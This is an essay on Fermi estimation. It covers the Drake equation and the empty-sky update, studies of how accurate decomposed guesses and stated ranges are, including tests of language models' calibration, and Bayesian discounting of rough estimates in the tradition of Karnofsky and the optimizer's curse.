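For the galaxy, the exact spread hardly matters once it is large. Since f_l cannot exceed 1, the whole upper half of the distribution means that life starts nearly everywhere, while most of the lower half means that it starts practically nowhere. A median of 1 gives the two halves equal probability, so that choice largely determined a result near 50 percent. Changing the median has a larger effect. At 10²⁰ the chance of fewer than one civilization in the galaxy would be 38 percent, and at 10⁻²⁰ it would be 66 percent. Nobody has good evidence for any of these medians.

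The table probably also explains why Lumina got 48 percent where the paper has 52, a difference Lumina could not explain even from the paper's code. The quartiles Lumina reports for λVt, 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 4 × 10¹⁴, imply a standard deviation of about 22 orders of magnitude, which is what 50 becomes if someone reads it in natural logarithms.

The shape of the distribution also matters. The paper describes a version in which λ, V and t each have their own range, with every order of magnitude equally likely. In Lumina's rebuild, that version gives an 84 percent chance of fewer than one civilization. It gives f_l an 84 percent chance of being almost exactly 0 and a 16 percent chance of being almost exactly 1. Lumina compared this with a model in which life starts on exactly 16 percent of habitable planets. The average f_l is the same in both, but the chance of fewer than one civilization drops to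 17 percent. Lumina considers the paper's distributions too extreme. It got 23 percent with a milder one, which favours low values of f_l but puts little probability on extremely small ones.

The evidence from Earth that might narrow the range is mixed. Fossils show that life existed here 3.5 to 3.8 billion years ago, fairly soon after the planet formed, which suggests that it starts easily. But all known life shares essentially the same genetic code, which suggests that life started once, or that one line outcompeted the rest. The early start is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, observers will exist only on planets where life started early, however rare such planets are.

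### Updating on an empty sky

The 52 percent doesn't account for the fact that we have seen no sign of another civilization. To include it, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord weighted each possible value of N by the probability that we would have seen no sign if that value were correct. They did this separately for several descriptions of what we have failed to see.

| Observation | Chance of fewer than one civilization in the galaxy |
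|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| No signal from about 1,000 stars | 53% |
| No civilization within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 57% |
| No civilization has re-engineered a whole galaxy | 66% |
| No civilization has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% |

Radio searches have covered so few stars that they rule out only an extremely crowded galaxy. The settlement argument is much stronger, because even slow spaceships could cross the galaxy in a fraction of its age, and a civilization that had spread everywhere would be hard to wipe out. But it relies on new guesses about how fast civilizations spread and whether they last. It is also the update that Lumina could not reproduce even roughly. I therefore trust the 99.6 percent much less than the milder figures, although the direction of the update seems right.

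Ruling out a crowded galaxy lowers our estimate of every factor in the Drake equation, but the estimate of the most uncertain factor falls most. Suppose two independent log-normal factors have standard deviations of 50 and 2 on a log scale, and we learn that their product is ten orders of magnitude below its median. We should divide the drop between them in proportion to their variances, 2,500 and 4, which lowers our estimate of the more uncertain factor by 9.98 orders of magnitude and the other by 0.02.

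This matters for the Great Filter, the step or steps that stop dead matter from becoming a civilization visible across space. If the filter is that civilizations destroy themselves, an empty sky is bad news for us. With the ranges used here, the empty sky mostly lowers the estimate of f_l and barely changes the estimate of L, so Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that it is weak evidence about our own prospects. They gave f_i a range of only three orders of magnitude to keep their graphs readable. Sandberg thinks the uncertainty could be about 100 orders of magnitude, in which case the estimate of f_i would also fall much further than that of L. He adds that the conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the early factors narrowed to less than about seven orders of magnitude, roughly the uncertainty about L.

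I think this reasoning about probability is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. We learn no chemistry from failing to detect a radio signal. Beliefs about f_l, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, shift because they were the vaguest to begin with, so a chemist with a firmer view of how life starts should update differently.

### Correlated factors

The calculation treats the factors as independent. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, had already shown how much can depend on this assumption. They split the path to a civilization visible across the universe into three steps: a suitable planet develops primitive life, that life leads to a civilization like ours, and that civilization becomes visible. They then asked how finding primitive life on one other planet should affect our estimate of the chance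 of the last step.

If the three chances are independent, the discovery is bad news. There are perhaps 10²² suitable planets and no visible civilizations, so at least one of the chances must be tiny, and if the first isn't, the other two are more likely to be. Verendel and Häggström got this result both when they treated every value as equally likely and when they treated every order of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as equally likely. But the chances might be linked, since some universes might favor complexity at every level and others hinder it. When they made the three chances equal, the same discovery became good news. They consider that assumption too extreme to be a very good choice, though the discovery is still good news when a small share of independent values is mixed in.

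Sandberg replies that Drake divided the problem into naturally independent parts and that correlations probably don't upset the results. That seems right for the chance of an empty galaxy. The six other factors have a combined spread of only 2.6, so even if they all rose and fell together with λVt, that chance would drop only from 52 percent to about 47 percent. The reply is weaker for the lesson about our own future, because correlation can reverse that lesson.

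### Should our own existence count?

One commenter on Lumina's article objected that the calculation doesn't account for the one civilization we know of in the galaxy, ours. If low values of f_l make our existence unlikely, our existence is evidence against them.

The usual reply is that anyone who asks the question will find that they exist, whether life is common or arises on only one planet in 10²⁰. Verendel and Häggström take this side but describe the issue as unsettled. The answer depends on whether we should favour hypotheses that imply more observers like us. Someone who accepts that principle (the self-indication assumption) should move a lot of probability back towards common life. Refining the ranges would not settle the disagreement.

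### What the ranges refute

Another commenter on Lumina's article complained that the method sidesteps the dispute. Some astronomers think civilizations are common and others think we are alone, so the commenter argued that anyone could give each view a 50 percent chance and claim to have resolved the paradox.

I think this objection is about right when applied to the 52 percent figure, which mostly reflects where the authors put the median for the origin of life and should count for little as evidence of how likely we are to be alone. The objection fails against the paper's main claim, because the two sides need different evidence. Someone who says the galaxy must be full of civilizations has to show that none of the seven factors is extremely small, while someone who doubts it only has to show that one of them might be. The factor f_l might be, since nobody has a defensible lower limit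 for it.

So we can use a product with an unmeasured factor to refute a confident conclusion without knowing the product's value. The refutation is also much less sensitive to the assumptions than the number is. The versions above put the chance of fewer than one civilization in the galaxy, before any search, at 10 to 84 percent, and even 10 percent is enough to make an empty galaxy unsurprising. The claim that we may well be alone in the observable universe is far more sensitive, since its probability drops from 38 percent to under 1 percent if the spread of λVt is 5 instead of 50.

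A single discovery could still overturn the estimate. Lumina calculated that if a probe found life that had started independently on Saturn's moon Titan, the chance of fewer than one detectable civilization in the galaxy would fall from 48 percent to under 7 percent. Most of that fall would come from f_l, which would rise to nearly 1, and the rest from counting moons as well as planets as places where life can start.

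## How accurate guessed factors are

Nobody knows the fraction of habitable planets where life starts, so guesses about it can't be checked. But since the 1970s, researchers have checked guesses about ordinary quantities by asking people for numbers that appear in almanacs and government statistics, then comparing their answers with the published figures. Most Fermi estimates assume that people guess the parts of a quantity better than the whole, and that the ranges they give for the parts are wide enough. The results are evidence about both assumptions.

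### Guessing the parts or the whole

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School in Philadelphia up to five questions. In each class, about half of the students guessed the answers directly. The others guessed the value of each factor in a list written by people who did not know the answers, and the researchers combined these guesses. One question asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Its factors were the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs that each Polaroid owner used in a year, and the share of that film that was colour.

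The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the guess and the truth by the smaller, so a guess ten times too high or too low has an error of 10. Tests on three groups of students gave 13 comparisons. Guessing factors gave the smaller median error in 11, tied in one and did slightly worse in one.

The gain from using factors depended on how hard the question was. For the number of families in the United States, both methods were typically off by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. For the weight of tobacco grown in a year, 64 percent of direct guesses missed by a factor of ten or more, against 20 percent of those built from factors. The hardest question asked how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent in for a chewing-gum promotion, and the answer was 66.5 million. In the two groups that got this question, direct guesses had median errors of 831 and 351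 times, and guesses built from factors had median errors of 148 and 185 times. One of the four factors was the number of cards each participant wrote, and probably few of the people guessing had any idea of it.

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar experiment in 1988 with 16 questions, such as the value of cars imported into the United States in a year. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong sorted those questions by size and difficulty. On six questions with answers of more than seven digits, where the guessers disagreed widely, a typical group average was off by a factor of 99 when people guessed the whole and by a factor of 3 when they guessed the parts. On five questions with smaller answers and closer agreement, it was off by a factor of 1.8 for the whole and 2.3 for the parts.

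They then ran their own experiment with 280 people recruited through advertisements in a student newspaper in Oregon. They randomly assigned people to guess either the whole or the parts. The experiment had ten questions and produced 1,078 estimates.

| Question | Answer | Typical error, whole guessed | Typical error, parts guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
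| U.S. presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the U.S. per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the U.S., in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
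| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

For the six large quantities, MacGregor and Armstrong report that decomposition cut the median error by a factor of almost 20. They subtracted one error from the other on each question and took the median of the differences. This overstates the benefit, because a fall from 93 to 73 would also count as a reduction of 20, although a guess 73 times too low is hardly better than one 93 times too low. Dividing the errors instead gives a median improvement of about 3.4 times, or half an order of magnitude. Most of the benefit came from area, car accidents and wheat, and on the other three questions the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

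The losses on the four small quantities also shrink when measured by division. MacGregor and Armstrong report a 458 percent increase in the median error, but division gives a median loss of about 1.4 times. The loss was large only on the question about immigrants.

### When the parts are no easier

Decomposition helps with large numbers because people guess them much too low. Three-quarters of the people who guessed the area of the United States directly put it below 2 million square miles, and a quarter put it below 10,000, which is smaller than Massachusetts. When people guessed the parts instead, the middle half of the resulting estimates fell between 2.5 and 5.8 million. MacGregor and Armstrong use a mistake in the 1975 paper to illustrate how poor people's sense of such numbers is. The paper originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, a thousand times too high, and later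 papers repeated the figure uncorrected.

People could guess the number of Argentine immigrants fairly well because it was small. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, a tenfold range. Guesses for each part of the decomposed version varied just as widely, so the product would have been less certain than a direct guess even if the errors had been independent, which they were not. The middle half of the products ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, and more than three-quarters of all the products were too high. Even for the U.S. population, which was one of the parts, the median guess was off by a factor of two.

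In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the formula. Armstrong and his co-authors also compared 11 students who broke up two problems themselves with 11 who got a ready-made list. The students who made their own lists did worse on both problems, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. People making Fermi estimates normally have to choose the factors as well as guess them, so the experiments probably overstate how much the method helps in practice.

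### How often stated ranges contain the truth

An estimator who gives a range for each factor can be wrong about the range as well as its midpoint. People's 90 percent ranges should contain the true value nine times out of ten, but they usually contain it less often. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) summarizes studies that asked experts and lay people for ranges with a 98 percent chance of containing the true value. Between 20 and 45 percent of those ranges missed it, when only 2 percent should have. Ranges that should have missed half the time missed 55 to 75 percent of the time.

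Breaking a question into parts does little to reduce overconfidence. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who guessed the whole expected 39 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 11 percent were. People who guessed the parts expected 33 percent to be that close, but only 9 percent were.

Scientists make the same mistake when they measure with instruments. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) studied past measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. They counted how often a new measurement differed from an older one by more than 2.3 times the standard deviation reported for the older one. This should happen about 2 percent of the time, but according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, it happened between 10 and 40 percent of the time. The physicists had allowed for the errors they knew about, and later measurements revealed others.

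Forecasts did worse than measurements. Shlyakhter and colleagues compared nearly 400 projections of American energy demand in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, with actual demand. The later projections were more accurate but had narrower ranges, so the errors were just as large relative to the ranges. One weakness is that the Department of Energy had published high and low values without giving the probability that the true value would fall between them, so Shlyakhter's team assumed it was 68 percent.

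The team also found that large errors were too common to fit a bell curve, even a wider one. They therefore treated the true standard deviation as an unknown multiple of the reported one. When they fitted this model to physical and environmental measurements, about a quarter of the errors were larger than two reported standard deviations, compared with 5 percent under a bell curve. For projections of population and energy use, nearly half were that large. The model assumes the multiple is at least one, so it cannot show that any forecaster overstated the uncertainty.

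Probabilities may be harder to guess than physical amounts. *A Meta-Data Informed Expert Judgment Aggregation and Calibration Technique* (Feldman, 2016) compiles 6,635 expert estimates of 1,788 quantities with known values, mostly from databases at universities in Delft and Maryland. The errors, measured as ratios, differed significantly in size between physical quantities and probabilities, though only 67 of the quantities were probabilities. One was the chance that an aircraft overruns the runway on take-off, which was 6.5 × 10⁻⁸. Four estimates ranged from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², or about 40 to 150,000 times too high, and their geometric mean was about 1,900 times too high. Feldman also cites a 1985 study of 48 employees at Los Alamos, who understated their uncertainty on every type of question, most of all on questions about probability.

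### Is overconfidence overstated?

Some professionals are well calibrated. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give weather forecasters as the classic example, for both rain and temperature. They attribute this calibration to forecasters judging many similar cases and soon learning the outcomes. Physicians' estimates of whether patients will survive are also reasonably good, although physicians don't routinely put numbers on them.

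Roger Cooke, who supplied the Delft data, goes further. According to Feldman, he and Probst argued in 2006 that experts can express their uncertainty as probabilities and are not consistently overconfident. Another reason to doubt findings of overconfidence is that researchers choose the test questions. A question with a surprising answer makes people look overconfident, even if their ranges would hold up on a fair sample of questions.

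This objection is reasonable for studies that use almanac questions. It is weaker for the physical constants and the energy projections, because nobody knew the answers when the physicists and forecasters set their ranges. The evidence supports the claim that people who get little feedback on a type of judgment usually give ranges that are too narrow, which is narrower than the claim that experts are overconfident.

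### Language models as guessers

Language models can now supply guesses too, and researchers can test them on far more questions than any person would answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 fairly small models that anyone can download on 529 Fermi questions. Depending on the model, 12 to 34 percent of the answers were within a factor of about 3 of the truth, and 30 to 63 percent were off by more than a factor of 100.

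Every model guessed small quantities too high and large ones too low, with the crossover typically at about 2 million. The trends that Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted imply that the models would guess a quantity of 10¹² between one and three orders of magnitude too low. Some pull towards the middle is sensible for a guesser who knows little, but in a product of several very large factors, this pull would make all the errors fall in the same direction.

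Language models, like people, tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test built from Fermi questions that American school teams face in the Science Olympiad. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok for ranges at several levels of confidence. On average, the 99 percent ranges contained the truth about 65 percent of the time. Asking for more confidence barely changed how often the ranges contained the truth. GPT-4o-mini's 90 percent ranges did so 63 percent of the time, and its 99 percent ranges 64 percent.

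Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges by measuring, on 500 questions with known answers, how much wider the ranges had to be to contain 99 percent of the answers. They then widened the ranges on new questions by the same amount. For all three models, the widened ranges contained close to the claimed share of answers.

Larger and newer models come closer without help, though on a different task. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models to forecast 1,000 numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the annual shortfall in silver supply. The models could search older news articles. None reached the 90 percent target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4 and GPT-5.4 with 75.3, while DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and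 the companies have released others since, so these figures may understate what the best models can do now.

Most models' ranges contained the true answer more than 80 percent of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of the time when it was above 100,000. The wording of the request also mattered. When the request did not mention a confidence level, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true answer only 68 percent of the time.

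*OpenEstimate*, by Renda, Ross and Andreas, compares models' guesses with data to measure how informative the guesses are. Its 178 questions came from randomly filtering three datasets on health, company finance and wages. A question might ask for the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Such figures would rarely have been published, so the models were unlikely to have memorized them. The paper tested GPT-4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Llama 3.1, each of which had to answer with a probability distribution. These distributions were about as informative as five cases drawn at random from the data, although some models did worse, and the smaller Llama misread the units.

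The average of five random cases is typically off by 45 percent of the standard deviation between individual cases, so its accuracy depends on how much the quantity varies. It is a fair estimate of average body weight but a poor one of average start-up funding, because a few companies raise enormous sums.

| o4-mini compared with data alone | Health | Company finance | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess closer to the truth than 5 cases | 74% | 51% | 37% |
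| Guess closer to the truth than 30 cases | 38% | 51% | 9% |
| Guess plus 5 cases closer than 5 cases alone | 70% | 70% | 71% |

The last row matters most to someone who has a little data. Adding the guess improved the estimate about 70 percent of the time in all three fields, even for wages, where the guess was poor by itself. The study chose its questions at random, so it is also relevant to the complaint about surprising test questions. The models were overconfident about health and company finance but underconfident about wages, so choosing questions more fairly reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

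### How much too narrow?

These studies are hard to compare because they use different confidence levels. But if errors follow a bell curve, we can calculate how many times wider the ranges should have been to contain the truth as often as they were supposed to.

| Ranges | Should contain the truth | Did contain it | Spread too small by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's guesses (Hammitt and Shlyakhter) | 98% | 55–80% | 1.8–3.1 |
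| Physical constants (Henrion and Fischhoff) | 98% | 60–90% | 1.4–2.7 |
| Population and energy projections (Shlyakhter and colleagues) | 95% | Just over 50% | 3 |
| Small language models (Epstein and colleagues) | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 79% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 62% | 1.9 |

Doubling the stated spread is therefore a reasonable first correction for a guesser with no track record. In the example with factors A, B, C and D, doubling all four spreads would raise the typical error of the product from a factor of 220 to about 50,000, even with independent errors. The correction still doesn't account for the very large surprises that Shlyakhter's team found, which no bell curve describes well.

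### Grading a factor by its origin

A range shows how uncertain somebody feels about a number, but not where the number came from. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation that records both. They called it NUSAP, for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The assessment is an overall judgment of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree is a set of grades for how somebody arrived at it. A common version of the pedigree for model inputs grades each input from 0 to 4 on four criteria.

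One factor worth grading is Muehlhauser's 52.28 percent, the share of accidents that he used as a share of deaths when he checked his estimate for passenger-jet crashes. A grader might score it like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: does the number measure the right thing? | 1 | It measures accidents, and some aircraft carry far more people than others |
| Empirical basis: how good are the data? | 4 | It comes from twenty years of accident records |
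| Method: how sound is the derivation? | 1 | It makes no adjustment for the number of people on board |
| Validation: has anyone checked it independently? | 0 | Muehlhauser found no count of deaths by type of flight |

The factor scores only 6 points out of 16, although its four significant figures make it look precise. The main problem is that the accident records count the wrong thing. A statistician who looked only at those records would miss this and give the factor a narrow range.

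The total should also be read with care, because excellent data can't make up for measuring the wrong quantity. A 1 is worse than a 2, but the scheme doesn't convert the difference into orders of magnitude of extra spread, and two graders may disagree. The grades are most useful for deciding which factor to investigate first.

### Factors that nobody can check

All of these studies used quantities whose values somebody already knew or later found out, so they can't directly show how accurate guesses are for a factor that nobody can check. Those guesses are probably worse. Almanacs list things that people have been able to count, which tend to be more familiar than the chemistry of early planets. People who guess uncheckable factors also never get the feedback that weather forecasters get.

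The ranges for physical constants and energy projections are the closest match to guessed factors, because the people who set them could not check them at the time. But the physicists had measurements, and the energy forecasters had decades of records. People who have neither and still give narrow ranges are probably at least as overconfident.

A range for an unmeasured factor is not necessarily too narrow. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord admit that they know almost nothing about the origin of life, and they made their range for it so wide that doubling it would barely change their result for the galaxy.

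Calibration is meaningless for a factor without an agreed definition, such as the number of operations per signal at a synapse, because there is no true value for a range to contain.

Corrections based on known answers don't transfer easily either. Epstein and colleagues' method for widening ranges is reliable only if the new questions are of the same kind as the answered ones, and an uncheckable factor has no answered questions of its kind. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried a simpler correction on their 15 models, which removed the models' average bias but not their errors on individual questions.

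Cooke's method for panels of experts is meant to get around this. The experts answer both the question that matters and others from the same field whose answers are already known or soon will be. Those who do well on these other questions get more weight in the final estimate. This can expose an expert whose ranges are habitually too narrow. The method still assumes that someone who judges the checkable questions well also judges the uncheckable one well, which is more plausible for the strength of a dam than for the origin of life.

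MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a test of decomposition that doesn't require knowing the answer. One group guesses the whole, another guesses the parts, and the estimator uses whichever method produces closer agreement. In their own experiments, this rule would have selected the more accurate method for nine of the ten questions. The exception was the number of car accidents, where decomposition helped most. People who guessed that number directly agreed more closely with one another than people who guessed the parts, but their typical error was 50 times larger. An estimator could run the same test on an unmeasured quantity but couldn't recognize such an exception.

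## How far an estimate should move a belief

A reader who already has a view when they see an estimate should usually end up with a belief somewhere between the two. How far they move toward the estimate depends on how uncertain it is and how uncertain their earlier view was.

### The estimate as a noisy reading

An estimate works like a reading from an imprecise instrument. On the logarithmic scale,

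estimate = true value + error

where the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the estimate's spread is its typical size. The reader's prior has a centre and a spread too. If both are bell curves and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

weight = prior spread² / (prior spread² + estimate spread²)

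new centre = prior centre + weight × (estimate − prior centre)

The weight is how far the reader should move from their prior towards the estimate, as a fraction of the gap between the two. At a weight of 0 they ignore the estimate, and at 1 they adopt it.

Suppose a reader's prior is centred on 10³⁰ with a spread of 3 orders of magnitude, and a decision depends on whether the quantity is below 10³³. The reader thinks there is an 84 percent chance that it is. Then they see an estimate of 10³⁶.

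| Spread of the estimate | Weight | New centre | New spread | Chance of being below 10³³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate | – | 10^30 | 3 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10^35.4 | 0.9 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10^33 | 2.1 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 10^31.2 | 2.7 | 75% |

The estimate is 10³⁶ in each of the last three rows, but it reverses the reader's opinion if its spread is 1 and barely changes that opinion if its spread is 6. A reader who hears only the number can't tell how far to move. A stated spread may also be too narrow, because people who guess tend to give ranges about half as wide as they should be. Doubling a stated spread of 3 to correct for this moves the reader from the third row to the fourth.

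The formula also requires the estimate to be a median, so a reader who has a mean should convert it to a median before applying the weight.

### Why an unbiased estimate can still mislead

The argument for discounting rough estimates in this way comes from *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was criticizing donors who estimate the good a dollar does by multiplying several guesses, then give to the charity with the highest result. They defended this by saying their estimates were as likely to be too low as too high.

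Karnofsky imagines someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and who makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Someone who took the guess literally would conclude that they should let the child drown. Donors who reasoned this way would also give charities a motive to hide their results, since a theoretical estimate would usually look better than actual results.

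The defence fails because "as likely to be too low as too high" describes the method before anyone has seen the answer. An estimate that comes out far above the prior is more likely to be too high than too low. In the row with equal spreads, the estimate is six orders of magnitude above the prior, and the expected error is three of those six.

Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. The beer-review site BeerAdvocate used a similar formula for its rankings. In 2011 it calculated each beer's score as if the beer had ten extra reviews of 3.66 stars, the average for all beers. A beer with one five-star review therefore scored 3.78, one with ten five-star reviews scored 4.33, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. Karnofsky notes that the site gave no justification for choosing ten. The site could have used its own data to calculate the right number, which is the variance among reviews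 of a single beer divided by the variance in quality between beers.

Many donors apply a discount, such as multiplying a suspicious estimate by 10 percent. Karnofsky objects that a flat discount does not depend on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is or how far apart they are. In the table, the correct discounts to the same estimate are factors of 4, 1,000 and 63,000.

### Does a bigger claim deserve less belief?

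Karnofsky goes further for Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. The stranger can always name enough victims that the expected harm outweighs the money, however unlikely the threat is.

Karnofsky measures the value of an action in ordinary units, with a prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims a value of X, and Karnofsky gives the claim an error as large as X itself. The formula then gives an expected value of

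X / (X² + 1)

Past a certain point, the bigger a claimed threat is, the less attention it deserves. A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01.

This result assumes that the error grows with the claim. With a fixed, known spread, a more extreme estimate always moves the reader further. But a weaker assumption is enough, because readers seldom know an estimate's spread, and a surprising answer is a reason to suspect a large one. Suppose the reader in the table thinks the spread is equally likely to be 1 or 6. An estimate of 10³⁶ should move their centre to 10^32.6, but an estimate of 10³⁹ should move it only to 10^32.3. The higher estimate is so unlikely with a spread of 1 that the reader should conclude the spread is almost certainly 6.

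The shape of the prior also matters. The philosopher Toby Ord, who later worked on the Drake calculation, replied to Karnofsky on behalf of Giving What We Can, whose estimates Karnofsky's post had criticized. Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, but not that the prior should always be a bell curve on a linear or logarithmic scale. Some health programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost, so a log-normal distribution doesn't fit either end. He thought the log-normal was also wrong for Pascal's mugging.

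A bell curve assigns almost no probability to extreme values. A reader with the prior in the table gives odds of a billion to one against anything 18 orders of magnitude above the centre. If such values are more common than that, the reader will dismiss true reports of them as mistakes.

### Where does the prior come from?

David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the prior's spread matters. He took an estimate of about $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and assumed this put the charity in the top 5 percent. If the cost per life saved spans four orders of magnitude across the middle 95 percent of charities, which he took to be GiveWell's view, a typical charity spends $4,500 per life saved. If it spans only one order of magnitude, which he took to be Giving What We Can's view, a typical charity spends $260.

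Barry later realized that these figures were only the centres of the two priors and still had to be combined with the $100 estimate. If that estimate has a spread of 1, the first prior leads to about $670 per life and the second to about $240. The same evidence brings the two sides much closer, but they still disagree by a factor of nearly three.

The prior for a beer comes from millions of reviews, but Karnofsky admits it isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, other health charities, or everything people do to help others. He prefers to rely on intuition, since a formal prior would include only what he could name and justify and leave out most of his experience.

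Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay by a former GiveWell analyst, objects that this isn't a Bayesian adjustment. Anyone who can draw their prior can do the calculation, so if Karnofsky can't, his intuition probably isn't a prior. The essay argues that being ignorant is different from having a probability distribution. Its author's example is the chance that somebody will emulate a whole human brain on a computer during his lifetime. He first thinks 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

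That is a good objection to reporting an exact posterior. It is a weaker objection to the claim that readers should discount rough estimates, because a reader can try several priors and see whether the conclusion changes. If the estimate of 10³⁶ has a spread of 6, prior spreads of 1, 3 and 6 give it weights of 0.03, 0.2 and 0.5. None of these weights moves the centre of the reader's belief past 10³³. To give the estimate a weight of 0.9, the reader would need a prior spread of 18, which means being uncertain about the quantity by a factor of a billion billion.

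People sometimes know that little, as with the origin of life. But Karnofsky warns against claiming such a vague prior just to take an estimate at face value. Almost everyone has seen the results of their own actions, for example, and so has some idea of how much good an action normally does.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates are less trustworthy when someone selects them for being high. Smith and Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. Muehlhauser illustrates it in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* with a choice between several options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is probably above zero, so whoever chooses that option will probably be disappointed.

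The more options there are, the more the best-looking one is overestimated. Suppose all the options are equally good and each estimate has a spread (standard deviation) of a factor of ten. The best-looking of three options will seem about 7 times as good as it is, the best-looking of ten about 35 times, and the best-looking of a hundred about 300 times.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every estimate towards a prior before choosing. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and share a prior, their order stays the same and only the expectations fall. Otherwise the order can change. Suppose the true values of a set of projects have a spread of 1 order of magnitude. One project's estimate is 2 orders above average, with a spread of 1, and another's is 6 orders above average, with a spread of 3. The estimates get weights of 0.5 and 0.1, so the reader should expect the first project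 to be 1 order of magnitude above average and the second only 0.6.

The remedy works only if the prior and the spreads are right. An optimizer who assumes too wide a prior will discount estimates too little and still be disappointed by the results. Coverage Critic accepts that the method suits organizations with records of both their predictions and the results, but argues that most philanthropists have neither.

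The curse can affect readers even if they don't choose between estimates themselves. If twenty people estimate the same quantity and only the most startling answer gets attention, a reader who hears that answer is in the same position as if they had picked the highest of the twenty. The estimator may have made no mistake, so checking the calculation wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Double counting

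So far we have assumed that the estimate's error is independent of the prior's. That is often untrue when factors are guessed, because people base their guesses on the same knowledge that formed the prior. Someone who has just moved to Chicago may think the city has few piano tuners because none of their friends owns a piano. When they estimate the number by multiplying factors, they guess that few families have pianos for the same reason. The low answer seems to confirm their belief, but both come from the same observation about their friends.

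When the two errors are correlated, the best weight is

weight = (p² − c × p × e) / (p² + e² − 2 × c × p × e)

where p is the prior's spread, e is the estimate's spread and c is the correlation between their errors. This is the weight that makes the average squared error of the new centre as small as possible. If c is zero, it reduces to the earlier formula.

With a prior spread of 3 and an estimate spread of 6, the estimate of 10³⁶ has these effects:

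| Correlation | Weight | New centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 10^31.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 10^30.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10^30 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 10^28.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the top of the fraction is 9 − 0.5 × 3 × 6, which is zero, so the reader should ignore the estimate. If somebody makes an estimate by adding random noise to the centre of their own prior, the correlation is always p/e, which here is 3/6. Such an estimate repeats the prior less accurately and adds no information.

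Beyond that point the weight is negative. The estimate then exaggerates an error it shares with the prior, so a high estimate suggests the prior is too high as well. Hardly anyone could know the correlation well enough to act on this, so it is safer to treat a negative weight as zero.

The correlation also depends on the reader. The newcomer to Chicago learns nothing from an estimate made by multiplying guesses about their own friends, but a reader in another city, whose prior comes from a different source, might learn a little from it.

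Estimators also count their priors twice when they throw away answers that look wrong. Muehlhauser discarded his first estimate of American car sales, which disagreed with his prior. If he would have discarded any other estimate that disagreed, he couldn't treat the one he kept as independent support for the prior.

### Learning without new facts

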